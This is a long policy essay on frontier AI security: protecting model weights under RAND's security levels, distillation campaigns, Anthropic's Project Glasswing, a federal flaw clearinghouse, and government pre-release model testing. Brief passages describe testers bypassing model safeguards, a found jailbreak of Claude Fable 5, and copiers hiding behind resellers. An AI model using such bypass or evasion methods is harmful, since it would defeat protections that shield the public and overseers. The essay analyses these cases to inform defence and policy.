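RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each class. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
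|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Standard security products, more than one proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Storage of weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, elite teams that stage attacks |
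| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | A network with no outside connection, supervision of everyone who enters, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a one in ten chance of getting through any single layer, the chance of getting through two would be one in 100, and through four, one in 10,000. But an employee with access through all four layers would remove most of that protection, so the higher levels address staff as much as software.

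The hardware limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. If they fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out at most 100 kilobytes a second, copying them would take about 230 days, while users could still receive more than 15,000 words a second in total. But a service with millions of users needs a much higher limit, and raising the limit makes theft faster. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate use without stopping thieves.

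The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

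### Where companies stand in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below SL3. The *Financial Times* attributed this assessment on December 4 to two people familiar with security reviews, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

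Anthropic's own statements are better evidence, since the company had no reason to make itself look worse. In an August risk report, it described sophisticated insiders and state attackers who exploit unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It said that neither its own security nor that of any other frontier developer was good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in 2025.

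An attacker doesn't need a state's resources to break into a frontier AI developer. In September, three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Getting into some of a company's systems is much easier than stealing its model weights, but it is often the first step.

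*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. RAND published these security levels more than two years ago. If the estimate is roughly right, the companies that fall short of SL3 have had enough time and money to reach it without government help, but chose to spend both on other things. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

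### What the highest level would take

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the requirements for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The requirements are meant to protect against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

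Their design keeps the weights in small enclaves inside an isolated network. Each enclave sits in a single building, runs only approved code and has a physical limit on outgoing data. Staff must carry anything over that limit between buildings on encrypted disks. The buildings follow American construction rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and nobody works alone in the most sensitive areas.

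This would seriously burden a company that trains one model across several data centres, and the draft concedes that such training may become infeasible. Today's AI chips also lack some of the necessary protections, which chip makers would need years to add. A chatbot couldn't run on an isolated network, because customers need to reach it. The design mainly suits a model that a company keeps for its own research, and the Task Force's primary use case is automated AI research.

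The Task Force aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for companies to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. Gekker and colleagues think SL5 will take at least five years even with active government support, which means 2031 or later. The Task Force expects AI to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5 if current trends continue, according to its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

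All these estimates come from a small group of people. Sella Nevo led RAND's 2024 study and is a senior contributor to *AI Security Priorities*. Three of his co-authors on the newer paper work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and governments and could profit from the paper's recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias. The people who know most about a new field often earn their living in it, but a government about to spend billions should also consult people with no financial stake in the advice.

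### Who can do what

Neither companies nor governments could protect a frontier model from a major state alone.

| Task | Who can do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to weights, networks and hardware | Companies | They run the systems and change them constantly |
| Setting and enforcing rules for staff | Companies | They know who needs access to do their job |
| Warning of foreign operations | Governments | They run the foreign intelligence services |
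| Granting security clearances | Governments | They hold the records and legal powers |
| Prosecuting thieves | Governments | They enforce criminal law |
| Retaliating against another state | Governments | They conduct foreign relations |
| Staging attacks to test defences | Either | Private teams are quicker to hire, government teams know secret methods |
| Checking staff backgrounds | Either | Companies can interview referees, governments can search secret files |
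| Writing standards and auditing companies | Either | Each has part of the knowledge |
| Researching safer chips and encryption | Either | The results can help every developer |
| Building secure data centres | Either | Companies build faster, governments have guarded sites |

Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge applies well to the first two tasks. An official in Washington can't know that an engineer changed teams last week and no longer needs access to the weights.

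Governments have not yet fully used the powers that only they hold. Gekker and colleagues point out that the United States has never said what it would do to a state that stole a frontier model, so a foreign government may expect little punishment. They propose a detailed secret policy and a shorter, vaguer public warning. American agencies can usually tell who carried out a major hack, but proving it in public is harder, and a prominent warning would also show attackers which targets are worth attacking. Still, only governments can threaten sanctions, and doing so costs little compared with building a data centre.

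Background checks can involve trade-offs between cost, speed, secrecy and trust. In its draft, the Task Force sets out five grades of staff vetting, which it calls the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearances, but it leaves open whether any private check could catch a trained spy. A government could search files that companies never see, but it might take many months per person. American clearances also normally go only to citizens, while AI companies hire researchers worldwide. A sensible compromise would be government checks for the few dozen people with the most access to the model weights and private checks for everyone else.

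The main difficulty with staged attacks is trust. Government hackers can test a company against methods that private testers don't have, but they also learn exactly where its defences are weak. The company has to trust them not to use that knowledge themselves, and the government has to trust the company with some of its most secret techniques.

### Who should pay?

Suppose that SL5 would cost a company $3 billion and reduce the chance of theft from 10% to 2%. If a theft would cost the company $20 billion, the protection is worth 8% of that, or $1.6 billion, so the company won't buy it. If the theft would also cost other people $50 billion, the protection is worth another $4 billion to them, so somebody ought to buy it. There are four main ways to make that happen.

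The simplest option is to let companies pay for whatever protection they think is worthwhile. In the example, a company that stood to lose $40 billion would gain $3.2 billion from the protection and buy it without help. This is the strongest free-market reply, and it is plausible because investors value AI companies at hundreds of billions of dollars. But a secret theft by a foreign state might barely affect a company's value. The companies' failure to finish SL3, which protects them against ordinary criminals and commercial rivals, also suggests that owners don't always guard valuable property as well as the theory predicts. Competition gives the companies a reason to delay security work, since strict rules slow research.

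A subsidy of a little over $1.4 billion would also persuade the company in the example. But taxpayers would be giving money to some of the richest businesses in the world, which might have bought part of the protection anyway. This objection is weaker for research that every developer can use, such as hardware that runs a model without ever exposing its weights. Such research is a public good, so companies left to themselves will do too little of it. The government can also refuse to buy AI services from companies below a certain level of security.

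Mandatory standards put the cost on the companies and their customers. They also ease the pressure to race, since they bind every rival. But a detailed law can go out of date or turn into a checklist, and it favours established firms. RAND stresses that its security levels are not a compliance regime. There is a good case for requiring something close to SL3 for the most capable models, since specialists broadly agree on what it involves and private funding can cover it. A law could reasonably stop short of SL5 for now, because experts still disagree on the technical questions and requiring it would commit everyone to one side.

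Government-run secure data centres are the most ambitious option. Gekker and colleagues suggest starting with the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already guard nuclear secrets. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top security level. A government site could offer armed guards, counterintelligence and legal protections that companies can't buy. But it wouldn't necessarily be safe. Several American intelligence agencies are among RAND's examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security.

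The deeper fear is that help with security will turn into control. A government that owns the building can decide who enters, which computers run and, in a dispute, whether the company can reach its own model. Companies have recent reason to worry, since the US government used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models. Some people want the government to know more about companies' models than it does now. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, argues that developers should have to disclose powerful models to the government even if they never release them. There may be good reasons to require this, but they have little to do with preventing theft.

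Different kinds of help carry very different risks of control. A warning that foreign hackers are targeting a company gives the government almost no hold over it. Vetting gives it some, because officials could refuse clearance to researchers they dislike, and ownership of the data centre gives it a great deal. It makes sense to start with warnings, deterrence and shared research, and to accept government buildings only for models that really need SL5. A contract could then let the company keep its own encryption keys and put disputes before an independent body. Gekker and colleagues propose something similar, with audits that a joint board of government and industry might oversee. (Outright public ownership raises further questions of its own.)

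### Copying a model without stealing it

Even perfect protection for model weights would not stop people from taking a company's other work. A researcher can explain a better training method over lunch. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways for such knowledge to leak and notes that it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Companies can limit who knows what, and the law can punish theft of trade secrets. But researchers have to talk to each other to do their jobs, and few would stay at a company that treated every conversation as a possible leak.

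A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers to a huge number of questions and training another model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Securing a model's weights doesn't stop a competitor from distilling it without permission, because distillation requires only the answers, which the company sells.

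In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the agencies' joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of exchanges. They used resellers to hide their identities and spread their requests over many providers.

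The general accusation is credible. Just Security notes that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service as early as 2024, and that Google later reported similar attempts against Gemini. Some details are less credible. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025. The agencies also call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, which the volume alone doesn't prove. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion tokens is a small share, although worked answers to hard problems teach a model much more than ordinary web pages do.

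The agencies say that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure is misleading because it leaves out the value of the copied answers. If they are right, catching up with the leaders is more expensive than it seemed, and would become even more so if the leaders could stop the copying.

Companies have good reasons to try to protect their models, since a copycat takes their customers directly. The agencies recommend watching for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and subtly changing the answers sent to suspected copiers. The drawback of the second measure is that a wrongly suspected customer would pay for worse answers without knowing it.

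But each company sees only part of a campaign. A hundred questions from one account look ordinary, but 20,000 such accounts spread over five providers yield two million answers. The agencies therefore also want AI developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. Government can help without running any company's detection system. It can make clear that antitrust law allows these comparisons, share what its intelligence services know about the people behind the accounts, and impose sanctions that companies can't.

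The speed of copying matters because some copies become public. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Z.AI's downloadable GLM-5.2 came within four months of the leading models in AISI's tests, and a downloadable DeepSeek model came within five. If copying helped to close that gap, spending billions to secure the weights while doing little to prevent copying through queries would delay competitors very little.

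## Who should defend software and critical infrastructure against AI-assisted attacks?

If other developers can match a leading model within months, attackers will soon have good AI hacking tools however well the leading developers guard their model weights. Defence then depends on whoever runs the targets. In most Western countries, private firms run the banks, the telephone networks and much of the electricity supply, while local public bodies often supply the water. (Commonly quoted percentages for the private share of critical infrastructure are hard to trace to an actual count.) Much of the underlying software is open source, so anyone can read, copy and change it, and volunteers maintain a good deal of it.

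The people who could prevent an attack are often not the ones who would suffer most from it. If an attack stops a water utility's pumps for a week, the town's residents go without water, which harms them more than a week's lost revenue harms the utility. A volunteer who maintains a free program for reading image files has no contract with the hospitals that use it and earns nothing by fixing it. The government may know which hospitals foreign hackers are interested in, but it controls neither the hospitals' computers nor the volunteer's code.

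AI has also left defenders with less time. Hackers can now use it to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The security firm Mandiant said in March that attacks using a flaw came an average of seven days before the patch to repair it.

### Project Glasswing

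On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release, so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the network equipment maker Cisco, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source groups.

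Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing on June 2, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

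In the first few weeks, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that made it possible to crash any computer running the system just by connecting to it.

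Anthropic sensibly withheld most of the details to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't verify the 10,000 flaws or tell how many the partners repaired. VulnCheck, a security firm, searched the public records of software flaws and found 40 credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of them explicitly attributed to Glasswing. Public records lag well behind discoveries, so this early count is a poor measure of the project's eventual value.

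The evidence is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. The May figures for reports and repairs come from its public dashboard, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from the dashboard's current version (Anthropic, 2026).

| Possible flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
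|---|---|---|
| Found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |

Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day from Anthropic and repaired about three. Most of the reports were probably right. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 94% of them. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without that check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, so some of the unrepaired reports will be false alarms. Anthropic may also miss repairs that nobody announces. Even allowing for both, the backlog grew by thousands. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough.

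Companies with paid engineers did much better on their own code. Anthropic reported in May that business customers of its Claude Security product had used an ordinary public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So the market already works fairly well where the code's owner has staff and could lose customers, but badly for widely used free software that nobody is paid to repair. Most of Glasswing's funding also came as credits, which suit finding flaws better than fixing them because they can buy a draft patch but can't pay a volunteer to test it. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic added a $35 million fund, again in credits, to help open-source developers make repairs.

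### Was the model really that dangerous?

Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as uniquely powerful, so the case for restricting it needs outside evidence. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how to use it to break in. The review combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

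The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. Compared with their 2025 level, 21 notable organisations published 142% more serious flaws in April and 262% more in May, but they had also started spending far more on looking for them. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The best counterexample to a large gain is curl, a program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage at finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

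This supports Anthropic's decision to hold the model back, because exploitation is the skill an attacker needs most. It also means a government that wanted to find more flaws in public software could have paid people to run cheaper models instead of waiting for Mythos.

### What Anthropic decided on its own

Anthropic, a private company, decided which organisations could strengthen their defences first. Big technology firms and one bank were on the first list of named partners, while most of the power and water suppliers waited another eight weeks. There is a good case for that order because repairing an operating system protects everyone who uses it. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models, and Amazon and Google are investors in the company. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose them because of these ties. Still, a public body would have had to publish its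 criteria, and an organisation it turned down might have been able to appeal.

A public body would probably also have been slower. The president signed an order on AI and cybersecurity eight weeks after Glasswing began, and the government's own scheme opened six weeks later. By then Anthropic's partners had been repairing software for three months.

The selection has since become more like an ordinary application process. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access and the evidence needed for each. A hospital's security team or an individual researcher can apply for the lowest level and should get an answer in two days. For the highest level, which covers simulated attacks on systems such as power grids, Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Anthropic can still withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks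 its policies, and rejected applicants can only reapply to Anthropic. In April, the company suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be better suited to such work. Such a body seems right for choosing who gets early access, because that choice affects people who never dealt with Anthropic, but it seems less necessary for running the scans.

### The federal clearinghouse

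Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect networks and essential services. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), separately provides for early government access to new models.

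The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, is supposed to work like this:

1. A company, researcher or agency finds a flaw. Participants tell each other what they are scanning, so that they don't all search the same code.
2. The finder reports the flaw through VINCE, an online platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs.
3. Software merges duplicate reports and checks whether each flaw looks real.
4. Analysts at the university's CERT Coordination Center take up the reports that qualify and contact whoever maintains the software.
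5. The maintainer writes a patch.
6. The clearinghouse tells operators which patches matter most, and the operators install them.

Merging duplicates could save maintainers a lot of work. If ten companies scan the same program and each finds the same 50 flaws, its maintainer gets 500 reports, which the clearinghouse could cut to 50. But private companies don't have to take part in any of these steps. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Under the order, CISA is to issue binding directives, but those apply only to federal agencies.

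Gold Eagle opened on July 14, twelve days late. The White House (2026) said the programme was already receiving reports, without saying how many, and would run on existing resources. A month later, specialists who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive still couldn't tell how much it would help. Katie Moussouris, an expert on reporting flaws, said the Carnegie Mellon centre had too few analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers.

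The free-market objection to Gold Eagle is that private groups were already coordinating repairs. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and the security firm Chainguard have each started a scheme to do so, and Alex Stamos, the security chief of another firm, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government had "no need" to step in. He wanted instead to restaff CISA, the government agency to which Congress had already given the job. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard and so has a competing scheme to promote, saw an important role for the government in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. That role is the best argument for Gold Eagle. A private group can merge duplicate reports as well as an agency can, but it doesn't know which industries a foreign intelligence service is planning to attack.

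Choosing the Treasury to lead was odd. It knows the banks, which were among the first users of Mythos, but it has little experience of coordinating repairs. It has also had trouble with its own security. Bracken (2026) reports in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that members of Congress questioned bank regulators about their defences on December 1, after hackers breached a Treasury system.

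The NSA's involvement creates a more basic problem of trust. The agency can use unrepaired software flaws for spying, which gives it a conflict of interest that Anthropic doesn't have. It kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a tool to exploit it. The tool leaked, and in 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The US government has a process for deciding which flaws to disclose, but a company that reports a flaw has to trust that process without seeing much of it.

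### Sharing information voluntarily

Gold Eagle is the latest in a long line of voluntary schemes. The CERT Coordination Center dates from 1988, when a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled a good part of the early internet. In 1998 President Clinton asked each critical industry to set up a centre for sharing warnings, and the banks opened theirs the next year.

Companies that face the same attackers have a strong commercial reason to share warnings. A bank that tells its rivals about a new fraud will want their warnings later. But each company would rather receive warnings than give them, and lawyers often advise silence because a warning may reveal the company's own carelessness or look like collusion with competitors.

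Congress tried to remove those fears with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing technical warnings in the approved way, exempts that sharing from antitrust law, and limits how regulators can use what they learn. But it doesn't excuse any carelessness that a warning reveals. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports that a lawyer told American Banker that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could still expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

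The law has also become unreliable. It expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it that November, then renewed it through short extensions. The extension in effect when Gold Eagle launched ran only to September 30, 2026, so a company now has to confirm that the protection is in force before relying on it. A permanent law would cost the government almost nothing and should appeal to supporters of a small state, because it only removes legal obstacles to cooperation.

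CISA is in a worse position than the law. It lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and the Trump administration ended an important forum for working with industry. The June order nevertheless gave CISA more to do, including helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. When the White House set up a task force on AI security in the autumn, CISA was not on it. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was still absent in November and describes the problems this may cause. A large bank can manage without CISA because it has its own security staff and contacts at the AI companies, but a small water utility probably has neither.

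There is little evidence on what sharing threat information achieves, and nobody has shown convincingly how many attacks it prevents. Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that use of CISA's automated sharing service had fallen sharply since 2020, which suggests that many participants didn't find it worth the effort.

### Reporting, standards and liability

Mandatory reporting covers companies that would prefer not to disclose attacks. The best evidence comes from American state laws that require companies to tell people when hackers have stolen their data. States passed these laws at different times, so Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could compare states with and without them. In 2011 they estimated that the laws had reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6%, a modest gain from an inexpensive rule. The market alternative is for a company's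 customers and insurers to require reports by contract, but those reports wouldn't reach its competitors or neighboring towns.

In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks to CISA within 72 hours. The requirement doesn't take effect until CISA issues a final rule, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for doing so. Reporting attacks that have already happened is safer than reporting every flaw, because a compulsory list of unrepaired flaws would make the clearinghouse an even better target.

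Security standards apply before an attack, and the market supplies some of them. Insurers and large customers often insist on basic precautions, and in Britain companies certified under the government-backed Cyber Essentials scheme make far fewer insurance claims. Some of that difference must arise because careful companies are more likely to seek certification. Private pressure is weakest on monopolies such as water utilities, which don't lose customers over poor security because households can't switch suppliers.

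A mandatory standard can fill that gap only if operators can afford to meet it. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations sued. Small utilities had a fair complaint, because a requirement doesn't give them the staff to meet it. Grants to help small operators meet a standard make more sense than fines for failing to.

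Software liability would make companies pay for the harm their flawed products cause. Buyers can't easily tell secure software from insecure, so a seller that spends more on security struggles to charge for it. Software licences also usually leave most of the risk with the customer. After a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike grounded thousands of flights in 2024, Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million, while CrowdStrike said their contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. Defenders of such contracts reply that a large airline can pay for better terms. That is a fair point about Delta, but a dentist usually has to accept the standard terms, and patients whose records leak usually have no contract with the software company.

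In 2023, the Biden administration proposed making software companies more liable, but Congress never passed a law. The EU has gone further, giving its member states until December 9, 2026 to apply new product liability rules that cover software, including harm from a failure to provide security updates. Individuals will be able to claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but a business that hackers shut down for a month won't be able to recover its lost sales. The rules have not yet produced results. A reasonable American version might protect sellers from liability if they follow good practice and repair known flaws promptly, because even careful programmers make mistakes.

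The EU exempts open-source software that people develop outside a business, and any sensible liability law would do the same, since volunteers who faced lawsuits would stop. Liability law would therefore leave the largest gap in Anthropic's figures. Companies that depend on free software pay for some repairs, but each benefits no matter who pays, so together they pay too little. The shortfall may not be large. By November, 4,458 of Anthropic's reports had no known repair. If each needed two weeks of an engineer's time, about 180 engineers could clear them in a year, for $36 million at $200,000 each. Germany has paid open-source maintainers from public funds since 2022. Such funding gives officials no say over AI models, and maintainers can turn it down.

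## Should governments decide when a new model may be released?

Paying volunteers to repair software gives officials no say over AI models, but testing a model before its release can give them a great deal, even where the law doesn't let them forbid anything. No US or British statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model. Yet in June 2026 the US government forced one company to withdraw its two best models and persuaded another to hold back its newest.

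### Testing by agreement

The American testing office, CAISI, was renamed in 2026, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows, though many people still use the old abbreviation. NIST, its parent agency, assigns it to make voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified tests for national security risks, mainly hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for hidden weaknesses. It can get classified knowledge from a taskforce that had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

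Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, does similar work. A developer gives the testers access to a model, often before release. The testers measure what the model can do, for example by giving it increasingly difficult hacking tasks, and separately try to bypass the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. They report their findings to the developer, which decides what to change.

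This can work well. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together would have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That December, the British institute reported that it had found ways past the safeguards of every model it had tested, although getting past the best-protected ones now took its experts hours instead of minutes.

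Neither office can require a developer to submit a model, insist on more time to test it, or delay its release, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline testing. But voluntary testing also has an advantage, because engineers will show more to a tester who can't punish them. Both offices learned how to test models from companies that didn't have to teach them.

### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

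President Trump signed the executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2. He had postponed an earlier ceremony less than two weeks before because he feared that a similar policy would dull America's technological edge, as O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, reported. Besides the clearinghouse for software flaws, the order set up a way for officials to see new models early:

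1. The NSA runs a classified test of a model's hacking ability, and officials set the score that makes it a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that chooses to take part finds out whether its model is covered.
3. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it.
4. The government and the developer together choose "trusted partners" who receive the model first.

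The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, so the public could wait longer. But earlier drafts allowed 90 days, and in BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a former counsel to Vice President Vance called the shorter period a minor win for technology companies.

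The order also said it did not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This was less of a concession than it sounds, because, as Just Security pointed out, the president couldn't lawfully have created one without an existing or new statute. Just Security predicted that the courts would quickly stop any attempt.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used an existing statutory power, export control. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). American export rules have long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it to that person's country, even if the technology never leaves the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for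 everybody, presumably because it couldn't quickly check its customers' nationality.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The same source describes this as the first known use of export controls of its kind. By July 1 the government had lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned gradually, while Mythos 5 was cleared only for American organisations (MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)).

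Meanwhile, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. On June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to a wider release. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

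In early August, roughly on time, officials finished the framework that the June order had called for, but they kept it secret. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed things outsiders still couldn't find out, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating developer may share its model with other governments. The question about sharing matters a good deal to Britain's testers because, as foreign nationals, they would apparently have lost access to Anthropic's models in June along with everyone else abroad.

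### Is this licensing?

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, argued when the president signed the order that it would amount to compulsory licensing. By June 26 he could point to two cases, and in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence.

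The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, reached the same conclusion from the other side of politics. Its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only" because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Its main concern is favouritism. An administration could secretly name one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's, or hold up a model while approving a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The paper presents these as possibilities and gives no evidence that either has happened.

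Agreement between political opponents makes the claim more credible, but both sides rely on the same two cases. The GPT-5.6 case is the stronger evidence. Before it, the Anthropic episode might have been a quarrel with one company, especially as the Pentagon was already in a dispute with it. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the request to OpenAI as showing that it was more than that.

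The main argument against the label is that OpenAI agreed to a request. Nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused, and the claim would be much weaker if even one company launched without consent and faced no consequences. But a company that changes its launch plans, waits, and launches after officials approve has behaved as if it needed consent, so the label fits both companies for those weeks. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it fits every frontier release since then, because the document that would settle the question is secret.

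### The reasons for acting

The government had plausible grounds for moving fast in June. Outside tests had found that Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend at turning software flaws into working attacks. RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that the White House worried about China's access to Mythos 5. The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to invent a problem, though it also builds its own models, which is a small reason for caution. A known way around a model's safeguards can spread online within hours, and a careful hearing would take longer. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

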